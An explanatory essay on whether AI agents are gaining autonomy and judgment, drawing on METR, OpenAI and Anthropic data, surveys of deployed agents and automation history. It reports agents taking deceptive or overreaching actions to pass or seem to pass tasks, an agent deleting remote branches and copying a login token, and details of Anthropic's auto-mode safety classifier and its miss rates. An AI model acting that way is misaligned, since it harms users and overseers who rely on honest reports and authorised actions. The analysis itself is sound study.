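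Courts can raise a company's losses directly by making it pay damages. Trout and colleagues point to wrongful-death suits over AI in 2025 and 2026, whereas earlier disputes concerned matters such as an invented refund policy. But Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often use their contracts to disclaim responsibility for losses from an agent's mistakes. The business that deploys the agent may then have to bear those losses, even if the provider chose the default settings. Lawsuits also take time, and a company that stopped requiring approvals may win many of its rivals' customers before it has to pay anyone.

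A government could avoid these calculations by requiring approval for certain actions regardless of the cost. Every company under that law would pay the same $5, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. A competitor abroad wouldn't have to pay it, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think such rules depend on international coordination.

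## Whether success at longer tasks brings independent judgment

Competition can lead a company to stop checking an agent's work, but that doesn't teach the agent to decide what is worth doing. Supporters of the capability view expect the ability to decide this to grow along with the agent's other abilities, so that an agent that can finish a month-long project will soon be able to choose one. Critics think agents have become able to complete longer tasks because of a kind of training that works much better on tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

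### Why judgment is hard to train

Reinforcement learning has driven much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics. To train a model to repair software, for example, a developer has it attempt the same repair many times, runs automated tests after each attempt, and uses training to make the choices that led to a pass more likely. The results are definite and arrive within minutes, so the developer can repeat this on a huge number of repairs.

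Choosing a research direction gives a much worse signal. A laboratory may need a year to find out whether it chose well, and even then luck can obscure the answer, because a bug can make a good idea fail. If promising directions led to a useful result 30% of the time and mediocre ones 20%, a laboratory would need to finish about 290 projects of each kind to have a good chance of confirming the difference from results alone.

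A developer could instead ask experts to rate research proposals, which takes hours rather than years. But this would train the model to propose what experts like, and experts are often wrong about which ideas will work. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that we struggle to judge how well people do this kind of work, so it's no surprise that we struggle to judge AI models. It predicts a growing gap between the capabilities researchers can measure and the ones they care about.

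Even a quick check can reward the wrong behavior. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. A reviewer who reads what an agent did can often catch it cheating on a software test. If the task were to write a convincing research plan, the reviewer would have more trouble telling a good plan from one that only looks good.

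### Why judgment might improve anyway

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) says this argument confuses being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. By his estimate, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He sees verifiability as a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work when feedback is slow, though they take longer. He also thinks models apply what they learn on checkable tasks to other work.

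This kind of transfer is plausible because long checkable tasks already involve judgment. In one test, MirrorCode, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR reported in June that agents could do this for programs that would take people weeks. An agent doing this work has to decide what to build first, when to abandon an approach, and whether a half-finished part is good enough to build on. The tests score only the final program, but training on that score also rewards good decisions along the way. An agent that gets better at choosing between approaches might also get better at choosing between projects.

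Todd's most relevant evidence is a test of research taste, in which a model designs experiments to find out, for example, how best to adapt another model to a task. A model with better taste finds more informative experiments and so needs less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. Todd also cites a set of realistic legal tasks. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of them, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

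The research-taste test shows that critics may underestimate how much of judgment can be made checkable. It does this by giving the model a goal and measuring how much computing power the model uses to reach it, so it doesn't test whether the model would have chosen a worthwhile goal. Some of Todd's other evidence is weaker. He notes that books with substantial AI-written content now bring in about 10% of book revenue, but evidence of what readers will buy doesn't show whether a model can judge which books are worth writing.

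Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. The first two are close to independent judgment. He still expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks. This could happen much sooner if someone found a way for models to learn from less feedback. He thinks the search for such a method is probably a verifiable task, because researchers can measure how fast a model learns. He also thinks it could succeed in as little as a year.

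### METR's tests of judgment

METR found in its June 2026 progress report that agents could complete work that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as reimplementing a program or looking for security flaws. They did significantly worse when the work required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. METR based this assessment partly on information from AI companies and partly on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

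METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks, including two that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they are well placed to grade the work. But they have no answer key, and a design can follow every instruction and still measure something nobody needs to know.

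METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Another account, however, puts the newest models borderline above METR's bar. On either account, the models did far worse than their results on software would suggest. But it's hard to say how far behind people they were without knowing how many human researchers' designs METR's staff would also have rejected.

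The other task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. One of the five tasks METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September was of this kind. It used a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and a model each score the arguments, and researchers compare the scores. Todd reports that models have improved steadily on LMCA for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

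Matching the experts would not prove that a model's scores were right, because experts can share the same mistake, but it could still increase the model's autonomy. A company that trusts its expert reviewers would have less reason to keep paying them if a model gave the same scores. The model could therefore take over judging whether work is good before anyone had shown that it could decide what work to do. Neither of METR's tasks covers deciding what work to do, because METR chose the assignment in both.

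Kapoor called METR's move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change, Newsroom America reports. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

METR's (2026) pre-release assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, shows the same unevenness. METR judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Much of the evidence came from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where training time determines the result. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the text of METR's summary, and METR approved the final version.

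### What agents do in AI research

AI companies use agents for real research, so their records can show things that tests miss. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, but people still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

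OpenAI's intern is therefore capable of long tasks but doesn't exercise independent judgment. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says should also work under human supervision. Its records show that a company with some of the best agents had not let them choose research directions, so we can't use those records to judge whether the agents would choose well.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It found that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a model after training.

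This spread makes the average hard to interpret, because researchers decide what to delegate. Suppose they gave agents only those two kinds of work, and 39% of the tasks were checks on training runs. The agents would succeed 46% of the time. If the researchers learned from experience and raised the share of checks to 60%, the agents would succeed 57% of the time without having improved. The average can also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder work, and OpenAI said in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

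The agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks, but researchers evidently still find them worth using. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. That spending makes sense if a failed attempt is easy to spot and throw away. A bad choice of research direction wastes much more work, because people may pursue it for months before they notice.

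Anthropic's agents may have sped up its research more, but outsiders know less about how. In an October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted the assessment, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

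Even if the estimate is right, a company can double its speed without letting agents direct the research. If people spent half their time programming and running experiments, and agents made that half almost instantaneous, the work would take about half as long and people would still make every decision they made before. The estimate is therefore evidence that agents do a lot of useful work, but it doesn't show how much judgment they exercise.

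### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do outside tests. His Google data come from the model card, or technical description, for Gemini 4 Argon. For each company, he compares the 80% horizon on its own work with the horizon forecasters would expect.

Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one number, to get the expected figure. Forecasters convert an ECI score into an estimated METR horizon, and Todd published one such extrapolation. Naam does the conversion for the models the companies were using and for the best models available on September 1. He also includes the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario.

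| Expected 80% horizon, from | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the companies' own models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI scores of the best models on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row corresponds to an expected horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing by the ratios gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam blames the tests, because their makers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong and so choose clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that fill most of a working day, even in computer science. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar criticism of METR's tasks, and METR lists automatic scoring among the ways those tasks differ from real work.

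Critics have raised three objections, which Naam discusses in an addendum. One is that ECI may not be the right measure. It is indirect, and METR's own long horizons are uncertain. But even for a large error in the human times, ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of only 2.3, far below 33.

Another objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. This matters much more at 80% success than at 50%. The imaginary agent from the explanation of METR's method has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Suppose 15% of its tasks are impossible, perhaps because the data it needs don't exist. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Its measured 80% horizon falls to about 10 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 2 hours 40 minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks were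 impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

In this example, impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon about fivefold. Combined with an error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times, that would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Nobody has shown that either effect is that large inside OpenAI, but they make the exact ratios unreliable.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls its redactions irresponsible. An Anthropic lead might explain part of the gap in the last row of the table, where the best models could come from any company, but it can't explain the first row, which compares the expected results of a company's own models with their actual results.

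The comparison also depends on how well the person doing the task knows the project. METR times people who are new to it. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI counts as 30 minutes might take one of METR's testers several hours. That difference alone would make the agent's horizon look shorter by OpenAI's estimates.

A comparison at 50% success avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably in that range or a little below it. On METR's tasks, the best agents, including one running an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 40 hours, roughly 10 to 20 times as long. This ratio is much smaller than the larger ones in Naam's table, but big enough to support his main point that horizons on test tasks don't match those on a company's own work.

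Naam's claim that agents are improving slowly is less secure. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters would have expected. But the rise from 23% to 46% since March looks fast if METR's formula applies to it. The rise amounts to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon if the slope is 0.6 per doubling, as in the imaginary agent, or about 2.6 if it is 0.4, which fits OpenAI's 12-minute and 46% figures better. Over seven or eight months, that is one doubling every three to four and a half months, similar to METR's latest rate. This calculation assumes that researchers kept delegating the same mix of tasks, but OpenAI said the tasks were getting more complex, which suggests they didn't.

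Both results could be right. If agents increasingly succeed at tasks of a few hours but keep failing at a fixed share of short ones, their 50% horizon will grow much faster than their 80% horizon. Such agents would be more useful to researchers who can check the results, but still risky to leave unsupervised.

Naam's comparison is better evidence about ordinary delegation than about independent judgment. OpenAI's researchers had already decided that these tasks were worth doing, and an agent that failed may have lacked information rather than judgment. The comparison mainly weakens forecasts that use time horizons on METR's tasks to predict when agents will run whole research projects.

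### Average success and dependable success

Users also can't tell from an agent's average success rate when to trust it. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues have measured reliability separately from accuracy. They test whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether small changes in the instructions or surroundings disrupt its performance, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They tested 14 models in early 2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

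Two agents with the same average can therefore be safely given different amounts of autonomy. Suppose both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds at four kinds of task and always fails at a fifth, so its user can leave it alone with the first four and never give it the fifth. The other fails at random on one task in five, so its user has to check everything. METR's horizon would be the same for both if their success rates varied with task length in the same way.

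An agent's errors do less harm when its work can be checked. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If nobody checks the steps, the project succeeds only 35% of the time. If a test catches every failed step and the agent's second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the project 90% of the time. Real agents gain less because they tend to repeat their failures, but the user can still see from the test where to step in.

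If the ten steps are instead decisions about which line of research to follow, no test shows which were wrong, so the user can't discard the bad ones. The user has to rely on the agent to decide correctly the first time or to recognise when it doesn't know. Agents were poor at recognising this in early 2026, when those that Trinh and colleagues tested rarely asked for the information they were missing. An agent can therefore be reliable enough to program alone for a month but not to choose the research that the programming is for, even if it makes the same number of mistakes in both.

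## How much autonomy people give agents in practice

Programmers rarely let agents work alone for long. A February 2026 Anthropic study found that a typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. But the longest turns had nearly doubled in length in about three months. This is part of Anthropic's case for a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise.

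If the overhang is real, something besides capability was limiting autonomy. This is compatible with the capability view if autonomy is only lagging behind capability and will catch up. Under the design and institutional views, people will deliberately keep part of the gap by giving agents less autonomy than they could handle.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used two sources of data. The first was Claude Code. Because Anthropic owns the product, it could follow sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of them involve programming. The second was Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude models for much more varied purposes. Anthropic could see only single tool calls in the API data, such as a request to run a command or send an email, and couldn't join them into sessions. It took a random sample of 998,481 calls.

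Software can measure how long a turn lasts without interpreting its content, but other results, such as how complex a task was or whether a person was involved, are Claude's judgments. Anthropic, which sells agents, was therefore using its own model to study its own customers. It checked some of Claude's judgments against internal data, but privacy limits kept its researchers from reading most of the records themselves.

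Only the longest turns, a small share of the total, grew longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th hardly changed. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter.

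People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval, meaning they approved no actions by hand, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

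Part of this difference may arise because the people who become experienced users trusted the agent more from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

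In the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest work (87%), perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. Its checks found that when Claude classified a call as having no person involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads human writing without any human directing it. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had nobody directly involved. Customers may have had people check the results later, which Anthropic couldn't see. The sample also counts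 calls rather than agents, so an agent that edits a file 500 times counts 500 times.

### From a smooth rise to an overhang

The agent's turns grew steadily longer across model releases. If capability alone determined how long the agent worked, their length should have jumped whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers that other factors contributed, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. It also infers an overhang, meaning that existing models could already handle more than people asked of them.

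Capability could cause all of the same smooth rise if users took time to trust each new model. Suppose a new model raises the longest practical turn from 25 minutes to 45, and users close a fifth of the remaining gap each week. Their longest turns would reach 29 minutes after one week, 38 after five and 43 after ten. The overhang would last a couple of months, but it would close without any other change unless another release reopened it.

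The 99.9th percentile of turn length also depends on who uses the product. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts over 45 minutes and the number of users doubles. If the new users take as many turns as existing users, but none that long, only one turn in 2,000 lasts over 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile falls although nobody has changed how they work. Anthropic suggests that new users may have lowered the percentile in this way after mid-January, because its user base doubled between January and mid-February. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The user base was growing quickly in the autumn too, so new users may have hidden some of the increase in turn length among existing users.

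Better software could also have made turns longer. Anthropic was improving Claude Code daily, and a better harness can keep an agent from getting stuck even if the model stays the same. The agent as a whole would then have become more capable, and the smooth rise in turn length would not show that anyone had been giving it less autonomy than it could handle.

Finally, users may stop an agent, or let it stop, because they want to make certain decisions themselves. Even a perfect programmer can't know which of two acceptable designs a client prefers. If choices like this account for much of the overhang, it could last no matter how good the models get.

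A study that followed people using the same model for a year could distinguish a delay in trust from deliberate restraint. The autonomy they gave their agents would level off near what the model could handle if trust were only catching up, and lower if they were holding back on purpose. Anthropic's data cover a few months with several model releases, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

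The short median turn doesn't support Anthropic's claim of an overhang either. An overhang exists only where a user could have delegated more and didn't. People ask coding agents many small questions, and an agent that answers one in 45 seconds isn't underused.

Anthropic also compared its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Anthropic's data was about 42 minutes. Anthropic says that the two figures are not directly comparable, yet still concludes from them that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison adds little support for that conclusion, because the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, not how long a person would need. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest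 turns may already have contained tasks as long as those in METR's estimate. METR's agents also worked without a user to answer questions, on tasks with no real consequences.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic counts this as further evidence of an overhang. But this is also what we would expect if autonomy follows from capability, and the figures don't show how much more autonomy the agents could have handled.

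### Approval fatigue and auto mode

Permission prompts provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them. In hindsight, the agent didn't need to ask in those cases, though nobody could have known beforehand which 7% users would refuse.

So many prompts can also cause approval fatigue, which makes the prompts less protective. Attention is hard to keep up when 93% of prompts are accepted, but that rate doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention. A careful user would also accept most prompts if most actions were harmless.

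Before auto mode, users who were tired of permission prompts could either run the agent in a sandbox, which took work to configure and broke when a task needed the network, or turn off all the prompts and go without protection. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to stop the agent from trying to help in ways the user hadn't authorised. In one incident, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, or separate versions of a program, on a remote server. In another, it copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

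In auto mode, the agent can read files and search without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks actions with more potential for harm, such as running commands or fetching web pages.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it then reasons about the same information more carefully. It receives the user's requests and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain hostile instructions.

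Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage lets more dangerous actions through but raises far fewer false alarms. Anthropic could have kept only the first stage, with the same model writing the code, and given users a safer agent that was blocked more often. Because the test included 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite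 the change's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The harness brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the actions it checked, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, on average. In Manual mode, the user might have to answer thousands of prompts for the same work.

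Whether this makes the agent less safe depends on how carefully the user was checking its actions before. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all the prompts, but arguably a step back for people who reviewed every action carefully, and says it can't replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. A person would have had to catch more than 83% of the 52 test actions to do better than the classifier, and a user with approval fatigue might well catch fewer. But a user who reads a prompt can also refuse a safe action because they would rather solve the problem another way, which a classifier that checks only for danger and missing authorisation won't do.

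Anthropic concludes from its usage study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. It recommends that they focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells agents, but approval fatigue is still a good reason to follow it.

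The February figures for Claude Code are from before August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default. The share of sessions that run without manual approval has presumably risen a great deal since then, and the new default would have raised it even if users' trust and the models had stayed the same.

People also used the product heavily, averaging 20 hours a week in a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Those hours could include close supervision as well as unattended work, so they are better evidence of adoption than of autonomy.

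### Organisations that stop agents within ten steps

Programmers may not be typical of agent users. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, but Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematical jobs at 7.6% of American employment. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where an agent's work is harder to check.

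Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of work in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents that organisations had deployed or were piloting, most often in technology, finance and corporate services.

These agents had little autonomy. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question. Even in a random sample, the true share behind the 68% figure could be from about 55% to 80%, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

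In interviews, teams described how they kept agents to so few steps. In 16 of the 20 systems, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each part on its own but can't change the order or the goal. Another agent investigates faults in software systems and writes bug reports, but it can't modify the live system, so engineers decide what to do. Only one system let the agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, with automated tests before any change took effect.

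Of the 20 teams, 17 used proprietary models, often the best available, so weak models don't fully explain these limits. The teams said they restricted their agents to make them reliable. Sometimes a newer model disrupted an agent whose software and instructions had been built around an older one, so the team kept the old model running alongside the new one.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that the ten-step limit instead reflects "genuine capability limitations". The researchers, at the AI data company Surge AI, gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online computer-parts shop. The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. The stronger models could mostly use the tools and follow a plan, but they missed things that a person would infer. For instance, when GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged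 under "returns", it overlooked one from a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived.

The two explanations are compatible. Teams chose to limit their agents because the agents made mistakes. The explanations conflict only over what should happen as agents improve. Some of the teams were using OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and the best agents' time horizon is now roughly 20 times as long as o3's. If the limits merely reflected capability, organisations should have relaxed them a great deal since then. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could instead last as a deliberate design principle.

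Developers could also have trouble proving that their agent had become more reliable. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks. The insurance agent's developers learned of its mistakes only when the mistakes led to financial losses or delays for patients. An organisation in that position might keep its ten-step limit long after its agent had become reliable enough to work without it.

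These teams also faced little competitive pressure, at least over speed. About two thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams reported that such agents were still ten times faster than people at the same work. Waiting for approval matters little to a company that has replaced a slow manual process, though it would matter more if the company's rivals were using agents too.

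### What personal agents may do unasked

Consumer agents now ask for fewer approvals than they did in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced purchases within ChatGPT that September, users had to agree explicitly to each step. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had embarrassed the company by spending $31 on a dozen eggs. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, asked before it bought anything or sent an email, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

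In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations. Each has its own cloud computer and runs on GPT-6 Astra, an existing model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Less than a day earlier, OpenAI had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. So the company gave an existing model more autonomy while holding back a more capable one. This doesn't make capability irrelevant, since the models of 2025 might have done the job too badly for anyone to want such agents.

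OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared delegating work to a dot, the company's personal AI agent, with delegating it to a chief of staff (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). But a dot's permissions depend on what it is doing. While its user is busy elsewhere, it looks through connected apps for ways to help, using only tools that can't change anything. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of a tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The dot found this task itself, so it showed more initiative than a coding agent that repairs a test on request. But its judgment was easy to check, because the tester could quickly see that he hadn't sent the invoice.

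OpenAI lets users choose when ChatGPT must ask before acting in connected apps, though the options can vary with the account and the app. ChatGPT can ask before it reads or changes anything, or read freely and ask before making changes. It can also approve low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. This last setting works much like auto mode, because software decides which actions need a person's attention. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts.

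A single approval can now cover much more than it used to. Since December 2, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with a saved password once the user agrees, and stay signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). One approved sign-in may therefore give a dot access to a shop or an email account for days, so counting approvals would underestimate the autonomy that user had granted. Other controls may still apply to what the dot does on the site, but OpenAI says its protections against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk without removing it.

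Many organisations also had to decide whether to allow dots. Until November 18, employees on ChatGPT's enterprise plans could use them only if an administrator turned them on. Since then, eligible workspaces have had them by default unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. An organisation that wants time to consider the risks before allowing dots must now opt out. Employees can pause their dots and decide what the agents may do alone.

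Meta's competing agent, Muse, can use a person's email, payment details and online accounts to complete tasks autonomously. AInauten's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life* identifies trust as the main obstacle, because a mistake with that access could be expensive. It suggests starting with a separate account, a strict spending limit and approval before every payment. Someone who follows that advice gives Muse much less autonomy than Meta allows. If enough people do, part of the overhang will exist because users want it.

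## What aircraft, remote-controlled robots and driverless cars show

Records of AI agents cover only a year or two, but engineers have been automating aircraft, undersea vehicles and cars for much longer. If autonomy follows from capability alone, these machines should have needed less and less human help as they improved, until they needed none.

### Ten levels, then four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They distinguished ten levels:

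| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided |
| 2 | Works out the options |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Chooses an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Chooses an action and takes it if the person approves |
| 6 | Chooses an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and tells the person what it did |
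| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Claude Code in Manual mode is at about level 5 for any action that needs consent. Up to level 9, the scale measures how much say a person has and how much the computer tells them afterwards. At level 10, the computer also decides whether the job is worth doing. This differs in kind from the earlier steps because it is a form of independent judgment. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

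*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, splits automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The space shuttle would score high on some of these functions and low on another. It had a system that could land it automatically, but David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, says the shuttle's pilots never used it. The computer still did nearly all of the acquiring and analysing, and it proposed what to do by calculating the right path to the runway and showing it on a display in front of the commander. The commander then steered along that path with a joystick.

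With early guided missiles, a person aimed and fired, and the missile then steered itself to the target. Because a person made the decision before handing over control, the missile arguably rates only level 1 on the 1978 scale, below the shuttle at level 3 or 4. Yet the person who fired the missile gave up control at launch, while the shuttle's commander kept it until touchdown.

### Mindell's case from the deep sea

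Mindell worked on undersea robots for 25 years. In his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he rejects three ideas about automation as myths. The myth of linear progress is that technology moves from people working on site, to remote control, to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one, when in practice automation changes the work and often adds to it. The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate entirely on their own. He thinks there are always people who give an apparently autonomous machine its purpose and use what it brings back.

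Mindell once believed in linear progress himself. When he joined a laboratory at Woods Hole, the American oceanographic institution, in the late 1980s, its engineers were convinced that exploration was moving from crewed submarines to remote robots and then to autonomous ones. Their submarine, Alvin, carried three people, while their remote robot, Jason, hung from a ship on a fibre-optic cable and did very little by itself. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, Mindell (2015) recalls that even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", the computer in charge was on the ship. The ship's control room, unlike Alvin, had room for a pilot and a navigator to work alongside a dozen or more scientists and engineers, who argued in real time about what they were seeing.

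Autonomous vehicles did follow, and they could leave the ship, map a stretch of sea floor and return a day or two later. But engineers then gave them acoustic links so that people could keep communicating with them, and some of the laboratory's newest vehicles were hybrids that could switch between remote control and autonomy. The crewed submarine Alvin also received software written for autonomous vehicles.

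James Kinsey, one of Mindell's younger colleagues, wanted to go further and tried to program vehicles to follow faint chemical and thermal traces to hot springs on the sea floor. He came to think this was the wrong kind of autonomy, because the vehicle would need a lot of context that it might not have. Such a vehicle was also hard to supervise. If it suddenly headed southwest, the people on the ship couldn't tell whether it had made a decision or broken down.

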